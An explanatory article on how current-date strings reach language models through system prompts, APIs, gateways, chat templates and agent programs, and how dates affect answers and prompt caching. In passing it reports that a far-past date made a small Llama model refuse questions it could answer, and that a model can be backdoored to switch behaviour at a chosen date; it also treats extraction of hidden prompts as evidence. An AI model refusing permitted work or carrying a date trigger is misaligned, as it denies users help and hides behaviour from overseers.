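# Current-date strings in system prompts as an input shared by every language-model session

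## How a date reaches a model and why it is shared

A current-date string is a short piece of text, such as "14 Jul 2026", that software places before the conversation in a language model's input. Several chat products add one, as does the formatting code that ships with many freely downloadable models. The user does not write the string and usually doesn't see it. Without it, a model cannot give the current date or work out the age of someone born in 1980.

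The string also has the side effect of giving the model the same date for two strangers who ask about unrelated things on the same day, and both would get a new date the next day. Few other inputs are shared by so many unrelated conversations, and hardly any of those change daily. It therefore matters how much a change of date alters the answers, and whether it could cause errors in many of them at once.

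### What a model reads in one session

A session is one conversation or one run of an agent, with its own text. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, often with tools. In each session the model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single digits, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, studied six open models and found that Meta's Llama 3 models use one token for the day, one for the month and two for the year, while a model from the French company Mistral splits the date digit by digit. In both cases the date takes up only a few tokens of an input that may contain thousands.

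Those tokens come from several writers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role:

- OpenAI itself writes the system messages.
- Developers, the customers who build applications on OpenAI's programming interface (its API), write the developer messages.
- The person at the keyboard writes the user messages.
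- The model's own earlier replies are assistant messages, and the output of programs it has called, such as a search or a piece of code, arrives as tool messages.

With open models, a chat template (code shipped with the model) joins the list of messages into the single text that the model reads. The common term "system prompt" is looser than OpenAI's vocabulary and covers whatever the provider or developer places before the user's message as background and instruction. The date normally goes in the system prompt.

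The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority for cases where they conflict. "Root" rules, which are set in the document itself, rank highest, and no message can override them. System messages come next, then developer messages, then user messages. So if a developer restricts an assistant to cooking and a user wants tax advice, the developer's restriction should take precedence. Guidelines rank below user messages. They are defaults that context alone can override, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's earlier replies have no authority of their own.

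The ranking determines whose instructions a model should follow. It does not strictly determine which of two conflicting dates the model should believe, because a date is a statement and not an instruction. Still, an injected date arrives in the part of the input that carries the most authority, often unseen. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may not know that system messages exist or what they contain. Users may not know about developer messages either.

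The ranking, too, is a goal for how models should behave. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions. The latest revision is dated August 18, 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the order of authority.

### Why a model has no clock

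Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they then stay fixed until the provider releases another version. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Running the model doesn't involve a clock, so the same weights and tokens give the same probabilities in July as in December, apart from small rounding differences between machines. As OpenAI puts it, an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. A model with a search tool can look up the date, but the date still reaches it as tokens.

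The best evidence on what happens when no one supplies a date comes from a Stanford study of August 2026. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure the year that a model assumes.

One measurement uses verb tense to estimate a model's implied current year. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The implied current year is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. Across 13 base models, which had not yet been trained for conversation, this year differed from the training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average, and by no more than two years for any model. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ends in December 2023, the implied year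 was 2022.

The other measurement uses ten differently worded prompts that ask what year it is. Base models do badly. OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave answers that averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example conversations, every prompt that van Adrichem and colleagues tried produced 2023, the year in which its training data ends. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 200 added to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. When they instead removed all examples containing years, it answered 2021 every time. Fine-tuning thus makes the answer consistent even without years in the examples, and any years they do contain help determine what the answer is.

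A model that is not given a date uses an outdated year it learned in training. Every session shares that year too, because it comes from the weights, but it does not change each day as the date in a system prompt does.

An injected date only partly replaces this default. The researchers wrote "The current year is ..." into the system prompt and tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B that had seen such a line in fine-tuning stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses was right in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A version without that fine-tuning stated the right year about half the time. Larger models did not reliably do better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B stated every year correctly and shifted its tenses to match for 53.3% of them, while Google's Gemma 3 27B stated 29.6% correctly and shifted its tenses for 25.6%.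 A model that can repeat the date therefore may not use it in the rest of its output. The tests changed only the year, not the month or day, and included none of the large commercial models, so they do not show how far a date in the system prompt affects the rest of a frontier system's behaviour.

### Which inputs are the same for everyone

The relation behind all of this fits on one line. In any session the model's output is a draw from

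P(output | weights, shared text, date, session's own text)

where the vertical bar means "given". "Shared text" stands for the fixed part of the system prompt, the same for everyone who uses a given product. The date is the injected string. The session's own text is everything else: the user's messages, documents, tool results.

| Term | Common to which sessions | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All on the same model version | A new release |
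| Shared text | All on the same product or template | Someone edits it |
| Date | All that received it on the same day | The clock |
| Session's own text | None | The user and the task |

Someone has to decide to make a new release or edit a prompt, and the change often leaves a public record. Anthropic's *System prompts*, for example, lists the successive versions of the text that the company's apps place before conversations with its Claude models. Zahran and colleagues chose to study the current date because infrastructure writes it from the clock, it changes without anyone deciding to change it, and operators rarely log it. All six of the templates they examined print a knowledge cutoff directly before the current date. Llama's template, for instance, prints "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023". That cutoff is part of the shared text and stays the same for as long as anyone uses the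 template, while the current date after it changes every day.

Models produce text one token at a time, and the probability of a whole output is a product of many smaller ones. Write W for the weights, S for the shared text, D for the date, X for the session's own text and y₁, y₂, ... for the output tokens. Then

P(y₁ ... yₙ | W, S, D, X) = P(y₁ | W, S, D, X) × P(y₂ | W, S, D, X, y₁) × ... × P(yₙ | W, S, D, X, y₁ ... yₙ₋₁)

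D appears in every factor, so it can affect a token directly or through earlier tokens that it has already changed. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) observed the indirect effect when they had Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step through exam questions. The date affected which tokens the model chose at the start of its reasoning, and those tokens led to different reasoning and different answers. A string unrelated to a question can therefore change the answer, and it has more chances to do so when the answer is long.

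The formula also makes the meaning of "shared" precise. Suppose two sessions exchange no messages and have no common documents or memory. Once W, S and D are fixed, the random choices made in one session are independent of those made in the other. Replacing D with the next day's date may shift both sessions' probability distributions at the same time. The formula doesn't determine how far or in which direction they shift.

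### Greedy decoding and sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding procedure builds the reply by repeatedly picking one token and appending it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, its adjusted probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

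Researchers who measure date effects prefer greedy decoding because it removes chance from the comparison. If the same prompt gives the same reply every time, and changing only the date gives a different reply, the date is responsible. Zahran and colleagues first checked repeatability by rerunning their baseline date, and all 24 combinations of model and benchmark reproduced the earlier text byte for byte. This check is weaker for a commercial model because outsiders do not control the servers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 on three test sets, twice a day for seven days, and each day's two runs gave identical scores. Matching scores are good evidence of a stable system, but they do not prove that the text matched. Greedy decoding can also give different replies on different set-ups, because the number of requests processed together, the numerical precision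 and the type of processor all affect rounding, which can change the choice between tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

For products that sample, counting changed greedy answers overstates the date's effect when two answers are almost equally likely, and can miss it when one is well ahead. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a new date reverses them. The greedy reply changes completely, but under sampling each answer's probability moves by only two points, which no single user could notice. If the date instead lowers the probability of a correct answer from 95% to 70%, the greedy reply stays the same, while the error rate under sampling rises from 5% to 30%.

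### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People easily go from saying that all sessions receive the same date to assuming that they all change when the date changes, and then that they all change for the worse. Each of these three claims needs its own kind of evidence.

Documentation and code provide good evidence that sessions receive the same date. Anthropic states that its web and mobile apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation, and five of the six templates that Zahran and colleagues inspected take the date from the host computer's clock. But some software inserts no date or a fixed one, and vendors write the same day in different formats, so the tokens are identical only among sessions that use the same template and format.

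Both date studies ran the same prompts under different dates with everything else held constant, and the date affected every model they tested. The visible output did not always change, however. When Zahran and colleagues compared two realistic dates, the final answers differed by at least one character in 38% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model. Far fewer answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

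The claim that matters most for safety is that sessions change in the same harmful direction, and it requires a count of which way each one went. Let fᵢ(D) be the probability that session i fails under date D. When the date changes from D to D′, the expected number of failures changes by

Σᵢ [fᵢ(D′) − fᵢ(D)]

Sessions are sensitive to the date if many of these differences are not zero, but they fail together only if most of the nonzero differences are positive. Suppose 60 of 1,000 sessions switch between success and failure at midnight. The total number of failures does not change if 30 switch each way, but it rises by 60 if they all switch from success to failure.

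For realistic dates, the evidence so far is much closer to the even split. Zahran and colleagues report that the switches within a model largely cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pairs of models on multiple-choice tests across the dates of 2024. Both models in a pair fell on the same side of their yearly averages on only 51% of dates, against 50% expected by chance. That comparison tests whether different models go wrong on the same day. It provides little evidence about sessions of a single model, for which the cancelling switches are better evidence. Neither result rules out a shared failure. Some dates far outside the present, such as July 1, 1963, made a small Llama model refuse many questions that it otherwise answered correctly, and developers or attackers can train a model to switch its behaviour at a chosen date. In either case, the differences in the sum could mostly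 have the same sign.

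## Where the date is inserted

Five kinds of software can put a date into a model's input before the user's message: consumer chat apps, the APIs through which developers call a model, gateways that resell access to other companies' models, the chat templates of open models, and agent programs. More than one can add a date to the same request. For example, an agent program may write a date into its instructions, and the API may add its own date above them.

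Some date lines are public. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its apps, and anyone can download the template of an open model. Others are hidden, and outsiders learn about them by asking the model what it has read, which is called extraction by prompting. If a model without tools states the correct day, that is good evidence that its input contained a date. Extraction is weaker evidence of the exact wording, since a model can omit, paraphrase or invent parts of the text it repeats.

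### Consumer chat apps

The company that runs a chat app writes the date into the system prompt. Users can't edit that prompt, although they can mention another date in their messages. Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude apps goes back to July 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page, includes the English text of a system prompt dated 9 November 2026. One paragraph of the prompt gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. According to the next sentence, Claude answers as a well-informed person from that month would "if talking to someone from {{currentDateTime}}". Anthropic's software replaces the placeholder in double braces with an actual value. The sentence therefore supplies both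 the date and a reason to use it, since there may be news that the training data does not cover.

Anthropic used nearly the same sentence for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, with a cutoff of January 2026. It also appears in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) compared that prompt with its predecessor in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. He found the date placeholder only once, a few lines from the end, and remarked that this position makes sense for caching, which reuses stored computation for the unchanged opening of a prompt.

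The published text does not show the value that replaces the placeholder. The placeholder's name suggests that the value may include a time of day. If it does, two conversations on the same day share the date but not the whole string.

In late October 2026, Anthropic's general description of what its apps supply still gave the current date as an example of the up-to-date information that Claude receives at the start of every conversation. By late November, the description gave Anthropic's current models and products as the example instead. The prompt of 9 November still contains the date placeholder, so the new wording does not mean that the date was removed.

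According to the November page, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, and that version applies only to some of the chats without web search. Every other chat runs on an unpublished version, so the placeholder is direct evidence for only some conversations. For the rest, the best evidence is the October statement, which covered every conversation in the web and mobile apps.

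Willison had already come across unpublished text in September, when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. A model's description of its own prompt is not proof, but Anthropic's later statement about unpublished versions makes this one more credible.

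Besides the injected date, such a prompt contains other clues to the present. The Opus 5 text includes the dates when Anthropic suspended access to two models (June 12, 2026) and restored it (July 1). Those dates stay the same until someone edits the prompt. Even with the placeholder removed, a model could infer from them that it was running after July 1, 2026.

The available wording for ChatGPT comes from a user's claim. *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an alleged system prompt that appeared on GitHub and then on Reddit in August 2025. The text identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives a knowledge cutoff of 2024-06. Even if the text is authentic, the cutoff does not show how ChatGPT's system prompt words the current date.

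### Model APIs

When called through an API, GPT-5 received the current date even if neither the developer's system prompt nor the user's message contained it, as Willison (2025) showed in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*. On August 15, 2025, he used a command-line program to send the model the words "current date" without a system prompt, and it returned "2025-08-15". When he repeated the request with the system prompt "speak french", it returned "La date actuelle est le 15 août 2025".

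The second reply was in French, so Willison's system prompt must have reached the model. It also contained the correct date, so his prompt had not replaced whatever text supplied that date. Two short requests are enough to establish this, since a model that had to guess would be very unlikely to name the right day even once.

OpenAI's later models work the same way. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in December 2025, they left the system prompt empty and relied on OpenAI's servers to supply each day's date. They also looked for other changing details a provider might insert, such as the user's location or the model version, and found no evidence of any in the models and APIs they examined.

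The exact wording on OpenAI's API comes from text that a user, Tommy Hughes, extracted from GPT-5 and Willison reproduced. It begins "Current date: 2025-08-15", continues "You are an AI assistant accessed via an API", and later sets a default level of detail of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text directly, so he asked GPT-5 about its level of detail and got the answer "about 3/10". He concluded that the text was probably accurate.

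*TO OPENAI*, a complaint on the company's developer forum, contains another extraction with the same date, preceded by the line "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-10". Hughes's version has no cutoff line, so either one extraction is inaccurate or OpenAI did not send the same text with every request. But the date line is identical in both versions, and its format matches the reply Willison received. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss provides some further support, because its published template also prints a knowledge cutoff directly before a date in year-month-day form.

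OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 confirms that the model already has the current date in UTC, and advises developers to drop the date from their prompts for that reason. If developers follow this advice, the date will become more of a common input, because applications that once wrote their own dates, in different formats and time zones, will all depend on OpenAI's date line.

OpenAI was adding text to API requests before GPT-5. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply apparently written by an OpenAI employee confirms that the company added a knowledge-cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini. According to the reply, without that sentence the model lacked information about its cutoff and was more likely to make mistakes about events of the previous year. OpenAI also wanted the API to work well for developers who had not read the documentation. The sentence did not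 include the current date, but a similar wish for convenience could explain both additions.

Hidden system-prompt text can contain errors that developers cannot correct. *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* reports that GPT-5.4 receives a cutoff and the current date even through the API. The model gave its cutoff as 2024-06 and, citing the system prompt, said it could not reliably state later facts. Yet one user got news from it up to June 2025 without a web search. A system prompt may therefore contain a correct current date and an outdated cutoff.

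OpenAI also appears to have changed the text around the date. A later extraction, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, lists defaults for formatting, length and tone that users and developers can explicitly override. A developer can override such a default with an ordinary instruction, but replacing the date requires the model to disregard a statement of fact already in its prompt. Developers have asked for a setting to change or remove the date, but a reply apparently from OpenAI staff in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* describes such a setting as "not soon".

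Anthropic's documentation separates its apps from its API more clearly, stating that updates to the app prompts do not apply to the Claude API. A developer therefore cannot count on the API to include the date sentence from the Claude apps. The documentation's statement does not specify whether the API adds any other text.

### Gateways that resell access

A gateway gives developers one interface to models from many companies. It may run a model itself or pass the request to a hosting company, so at least two businesses can add text to the request before it reaches the model.

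Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a date added to a prompt sent through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway. They tested Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba whose default chat template contains no date. They gave it an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, and asked for today's date. The model answered July 10, 2026, and added that it was relying on "your provided context", though the researchers had provided none. They concluded that the provider had added the date on its servers.

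The conclusion is sound, because a date Qwen3 had learned in training would have been old and unlikely to match the actual day. But either OpenRouter or the company that ran the model behind it could have written the line, and the test doesn't show which. The reply also doesn't show the line's wording. Without knowing who adds the date, a developer can't tell whether choosing another host would remove it.

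People who use an open model through a gateway therefore can't tell from the published template alone what input the model receives. A researcher could inspect Qwen3's template, correctly find no date in it, and still run an experiment in which the gateway added a different date to the prompt each day.

Businesses that build products on another company's API can pass on a date in the same way. Watermelon, which sells a customer-service chatbot builder, tells customers on its help page that their bots have the current date with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini but not with older models such as GPT-4. It does not say who inserts the date. The difference between model generations is consistent with OpenAI inserting it, but Watermelon could also have added its own date for the newer models. Either way, a customer who switches models can change whether the bot receives a date.

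### Chat templates of open models

The date lines in chat templates are the easiest to study, because the code is public. Programs often call a template through `apply_chat_template`, a function in software from the company Hugging Face. The template then asks the host computer for the date, writes it in a set format, and places it in the text ahead of the conversation. In the template for Meta's Llama 3.2, the result on 14 July 2026 includes these two lines:

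```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: 14 Jul 2026
```

The model's developer chose that wording, but whoever runs the model controls the clock and can edit the template. A host whose clock is wrong will supply the wrong date, which may be 1 January 1970, for instance.

Zahran and colleagues documented the templates of six open models. The table uses the same day throughout to show how the formats differ. SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face and Granite from IBM.

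| Model | 14 July 2026 in the template's format | Stated cutoff | Reads the clock? | How a caller can change or remove the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 | Yes | Set `date_string` |
| Llama 3.1 | 14 Jul 2026 | December 2023 | No, uses 26 Jul 2024 by default | Set `date_string` |
| SmolLM3 | 14 July 2026 | June 2025 | Yes | Put `/system_override` in the system message |
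| Granite 3.3 | July 14, 2026 | April 2024 | Yes | Supply a system message |
| Mistral Small | 2026-07-14 | 2023-10-01 | Yes | Supply a system message |
| gpt-oss | 2026-07-14 | 2024-06 | Yes | Edit the template or the finished prompt |

Whether the date remains when a developer writes a system message, shown in the last column, strongly affects which sessions share a date. Granite and Mistral Small put the date in a default system message, so it disappears when the developer's message replaces the default. Llama and gpt-oss put the date above the developer's text, so it remains. Two companies could run the same Mistral model on the same day, with the date included only in the sessions of the company that wrote no system message.

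Developers can also fix a date in the prompt without reporting it. In software released with three research papers, Zahran and colleagues found code paths that build prompts with fixed dates: 17 April 2025, 15 July 2025 and 28 August 2025. None of the papers mentions the date. The published results may not all have used these code paths.

Llama 3.1's template contains a fixed default date. If the calling program supplies a value called `date_string`, the template prints that value. Otherwise, it prints 26 Jul 2024, regardless of the actual date. By late November 2026, a program that never set the value would be giving the model a current date that was 28 months old. All sessions that use this default still share a date, but that date never changes.

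Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, list Llama 3.1 among the models whose templates insert the current date automatically. Zahran and colleagues are more specific, and give both the fallback date and the condition that produces it. Their account is the better guide to the template as Meta shipped it. The software that runs Llama 3.1 can still pass in the current date, so two hosts of the same model may supply dates years apart on the same day.

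Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, but it has the same fallback. It gets the date from a function called `strftime_now`, which older releases of Hugging Face's Transformers library lack. With those releases, the template always prints 26 Jul 2024. The code for one of the research papers that Zahran and colleagues examined requires one of these older releases.

The fallback date also appears in prompt records from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a prominent public ranking that Hugging Face used to compare open models. The records for Llama 3.2 3B contain 26 Jul 2024, although the run took place on 27 September 2024. Someone reading only the template's code would have expected the September date. To know which date a model received, one needs the finished prompt, or at least the template, the library version and any value that the calling program supplied.

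### Agent programs

An agent program sends the model its own instructions, which can include a date in whatever wording the program's author chooses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a function that supplies the date. If the program runs on the user's own computer, the user can usually record the outgoing request and read the date in it. For Claude Code, this is more informative than the published archive because, as Willison noted, Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

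The API treats an agent program like any other developer's application, so with OpenAI's models, the agent's date ranks below the one OpenAI adds. An agent built on an open model also gets a date from the template, if the template has one, because templates format tool calls as well as ordinary messages. Changing the agent's own date line does not change the date that OpenAI or the template adds.

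Each author chooses the wording, which need not resemble a template's. The developer who opened *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* in February 2026 was testing an agent that schedules events. The test included search results from a particular day, so the agent had to treat that day as the present in every run. The developer wrote "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06", an instruction rather than a statement like "Today Date: 14 Jul 2026". Even so, not every OpenAI model reported the requested date.

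Some authors put the date further down. A contributor to the *TO OPENAI* thread proposed adding the time in later developer messages, which would leave the opening of the prompt unchanged. The contributor noted that these messages would still compete with OpenAI's date, which they placed at about the fifteenth token of the input.

Programs that test models can also insert dates. Zahran and colleagues found that OpenAI's simple-evals, a small collection of benchmark programs, puts the fixed date 2024-04-01 in two of its system prompts. It saves those prompts with each conversation but has no access to text that a provider adds on its servers. If someone uses either prompt with an API that inserts the current date, the model receives both dates, but the saved record contains only 2024-04-01.

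## When the date changes: time zones, long sessions and caches

Software that takes the date from a clock also needs a time zone, because the same instant can fall on different dates in different places. A provider can give every user the date in UTC, the worldwide reference time, or give each user their local date. The choice determines how many sessions get a new date at the same moment.

### UTC and local dates

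If a server uses UTC, every new request gets the next day's date from 00:00 UTC, wherever the user is. In San Francisco that is 16:00 in winter and 17:00 in summer. A user there who asks for tomorrow's date at five on a January afternoon may get the date of the day after tomorrow. In Tokyo, which is nine hours ahead of UTC, the model has yesterday's date from midnight until 09:00. The UTC date is wrong for as many hours a day as the user's offset from UTC, as these January values show:

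| City | Offset from UTC | Local time when the UTC date changes | UTC date compared with the local date |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −8 h | 16:00 | A day ahead for 8 hours |
| New York | −5 h | 19:00 | A day ahead for 5 hours |
| London | 0 | 00:00 | The same all day |
| Delhi | +5.5 h | 05:30 | A day behind for 5.5 hours |
| Tokyo | +9 h | 09:00 | A day behind for 9 hours |
| Auckland | +13 h | 13:00 | A day behind for 13 hours |

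Local dates avoid these errors, but a new date then takes 26 hours to reach every time zone. It begins first in UTC+14, which covers part of Kiribati, at 10:00 UTC on the previous day, and last in UTC−12, at 12:00 UTC on the day itself.

Since 26 hours is longer than a day, each change of date starts before the previous one has finished, and three dates coexist from 10:00 to 12:00 UTC every day. At 10:30 UTC on 14 July, for example, it is 13 July in American Samoa, 14 July in London and 15 July in eastern Kiribati. American Samoa reaches 14 July at 11:00 UTC. For the next hour, only UTC−12 is still on 13 July, and the only land in that zone is uninhabited.

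If a particular date did cause errors, they would start everywhere at once under UTC. Under local dates, users in Auckland would see them before users in San Francisco, by 21 hours in January, which might give the provider time to react.

OpenAI's API uses the UTC date, according to the company's guide to GPT-5.5. Claude Code uses the local date on the user's computer, according to code shown in *Cache Optimization Patterns*, a chapter of a published analysis of the program's leaked source. An agent program can easily use both. If a program in San Francisco writes the local date into its instructions and calls OpenAI's API, the model receives two different dates for eight hours of every winter day.

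Google's Gemini API may not supply a date at all. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user thought it did not and another agreed after a quick test, though this is weak evidence. If they are right, each developer chooses when the date changes, perhaps without noticing. The developer who started the thread suggested passing in the result of `datetime.now()`, a Python function that by default returns the local time of the machine running the program. For a web service, that machine may be on a different continent from the user.

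It is unclear which rule ChatGPT, the Claude apps and the Gemini app follow. The date placeholder in Anthropic's published prompt gives no time zone. A user could get some evidence by turning web search off and asking for the date when the local and UTC dates differ.

### Why an open session can keep yesterday's date

A model retains nothing between requests. Claude Code therefore resends the whole context with every new message, including the system prompt, earlier messages and tool results, as Anthropic explains in its documentation. Whether the date changes during a session depends on whether the software rewrites the date line for each request. If it does, the first request after midnight contains the new date above replies that the model wrote under the old one. If it reuses the line from the first request, the session keeps its original date until it ends.

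When software reuses the date line throughout a session, only sessions that start after midnight get the new date. The open sessions that still have an older date t hours after midnight are those that have been running for more than t hours. If a customer-service bot's chats last ten minutes, almost none of these sessions are left by 12:15 a.m. Coding agents may work through the night, so many of their sessions could still have yesterday's date in the morning.

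When a user resumes a Claude Code session, the program by default sends the system prompt from the start of the conversation, even if a newer version of the program has a different one. The newer prompt takes effect in a new conversation, or after the program compacts the old one by replacing its history with a summary. Anthropic's documentation of this behavior does not mention the date line. If the program keeps that line with the rest of the prompt, a conversation that began on Monday and resumes on Thursday still has Monday's date in its system prompt.

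In *Claude is blind to time. Here's the fix Anthropic didn't ship*, the developer Edward Kubiak describes building a system of more than 30 agents on Claude Code and finding that the program supplied the date only once, when a session started. His agents made poor scheduling decisions and put wrong times on emails. Some of his examples, such as "good morning" at four in the afternoon, have a different cause, since even a current date doesn't give the time of day.

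### The exact-prefix rule of prompt caching

Keeping an old date can save a lot of computation. A model has to process every token of its input before it can write its first new token. In the usual design, the intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests start with exactly the same text, the results for that part are the same. A prompt cache stores these results so that the server can reuse them.

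The same dependence explains why a small change can require a lot of recomputation. Suppose an input has N tokens and the first changed token is at position k. The server can reuse the results for the k − 1 tokens before it but has to recompute the other N − k + 1, although nearly all of them are unchanged. Anthropic says that its API requires an exact match, and that a change anywhere in the prefix (the opening part of the request) means recomputing everything after it.

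The position of the date therefore matters much more than its length. If the date changes at token 15 of a 60,000-token conversation, the server has to process 59,986 tokens again. If the software leaves the opening unchanged and adds the new date in a message at the end, the server processes only that message. This is why Claude Code puts the content that changes least at the start of each request.

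OpenAI's date line comes near the start of the input, before any of the developer's text. If OpenAI's cache follows the same rule, all of that text stops matching at 00:00 UTC, and the model has to recompute each active conversation in full once.

Short cache lifetimes limit this loss. Anthropic offers a five-minute lifetime and a one-hour lifetime that costs more when the text is first stored, and each request that uses the cache restarts the timer. A date change at midnight therefore wastes cached work only for sessions that are active shortly before midnight and continue shortly after. Someone who stops at 10 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m. would pay for a full recomputation even if the date in the prompt had stayed the same.

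A prompt that contains only the date changes once a day. If it also includes hours and minutes, it can change 1,440 times a day, and if it includes seconds, almost every request begins differently. Caching costs give developers a reason to prefer a bare date to a full timestamp, which makes it more likely that many sessions receive the same string.

Claude Code's developers removed other differences between users for this reason. *Cache Optimization Patterns* reports that they replaced the path of the temporary folder, which contained a number specific to each user, with the fixed name `$TMPDIR`, citing a "cross-user global prompt cache" in a code comment. According to Anthropic's documentation, organizations do not share caches with one another. Even so, a developer who wants many users to share a cache has to give them identical text.

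### Claude Code at midnight

Claude Code's developers had to decide how to handle a session that runs past midnight. The date function reads the year, month and day from the computer's local clock. A request at 23:59 would contain 2026-04-01 and one at 00:01 would contain 2026-04-02, so the cache would stop matching at that line.

They solved this with `memoize`, a standard programming tool that stores a function's first result and returns it on every later call, so the session keeps its start date. After midnight, a second function adds the new date at the end of the conversation, which leaves the cached opening unchanged. The model then has yesterday's date near the beginning of its input and today's near the end.

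A simpler mode, which users select with `--bare`, cannot add such notes, so the session continues with only the old date. The developers knowingly accepted this. In a code comment quoted in *Cache Optimization Patterns*, they compare "stale date after midnight vs. ~entire-conversation cache bust" and conclude "stale wins".

The chapter estimates that a changed date would force the server to recompute about 11,000 tokens, but in a long session the loss could be many times that. The developers' comment describes the loss as nearly the entire conversation, which is consistent with the exact-prefix rule because every message comes after the date. The chapter doesn't explain how it reached its number. The only similar figure in the comments it quotes is for the block of tool definitions, which the same comment places before the system prompt, so a new date in the system prompt could not affect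 it. The estimate is best read as a rough size for the program's fixed instructions.

The chapter's other defense of the old date is that most programming tasks do not depend on it. This seems reasonable for fixing a bug, but less so for writing a changelog entry or searching the day's logs. The chapter includes no data on how often an old date leads to a mistake.

Keeping the old date line has no benefit if the user leaves a session open overnight. By morning the cache has expired, so the server has to process the whole conversation again. Updating the date line would then require no extra processing, but the program still keeps the old one. In normal use the added note corrects the date, but in `--bare` mode it stays wrong.

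Some of Claude Code's tool descriptions also contain a date. The function that generates it writes only the month and year, such as "April 2026", so that the text changes monthly instead of daily. In new sessions, both the tool descriptions and the date line therefore change at the start of a month, while only the date line changes on other days.

### OpenClaw and the wrong weekdays

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Its developers went further than Claude Code's and removed the date from the system prompt.

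In early January 2026, when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, its system prompt contained the user's local time. Each incoming message carried a UTC timestamp, according to an early version of OpenClaw's *Date & Time*. For a user in Chicago, six hours behind UTC in winter, the two gave different dates every evening from 18:00.

The line in the system prompt gave the weekday, date, time to the minute and time zone, such as "Thursday, January 15th, 2026 — 3:07 PM (America/Chicago)". This changed the opening of the prompt every minute. Later that month, the developers reduced the line to "Time zone: America/Chicago". Clawdbot's *perf: stabilize system prompt time*, the record of that change, gives better cache use as the reason. An agent that needed the time could get it from the `session_status` tool.

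Agents then began to get the day of the week wrong. *fix(system-prompt): hint session_status for date/time instead of embedding it*, written after the project was renamed Moltbot, cites three reports of this and attributes them to the missing date. The developers added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to use `session_status` for the date, time or weekday, and an automated test that fails if anyone restores the date to the prompt.

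A sentence like this helps only if the model looks up the date, which it has no reason to do if it already assumes that it's Tuesday. A companion change, *feat(gateway): inject timestamps into agent handler messages*, removed the need for a lookup by putting a timestamp in front of each message that did not already have one. Old messages keep their timestamps, so the start of the conversation doesn't change and the cache stays usable.

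The time zone can determine the answer to a simple question. In one of the tests for that change, a user in New York asks "Is it the weekend?" at 8:30 p.m. on Wednesday, 28 January, when it is 1:30 a.m. on Thursday in UTC. The program writes Wednesday's date if someone has configured the New York time zone, and Thursday's if its timestamp function receives no time zone. The answer is no on both days, but at the same time on Friday, the UTC date would be Saturday's and the answer would be yes.

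By July 2026, OpenClaw's *Date and time* described a similar arrangement. The system prompt contains only the time zone, and incoming messages carry the weekday, the date and the time to the second, in the host computer's local time by default. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the program also puts other changeable material, such as details of the current chat channel, after the part of the prompt meant to be cached.

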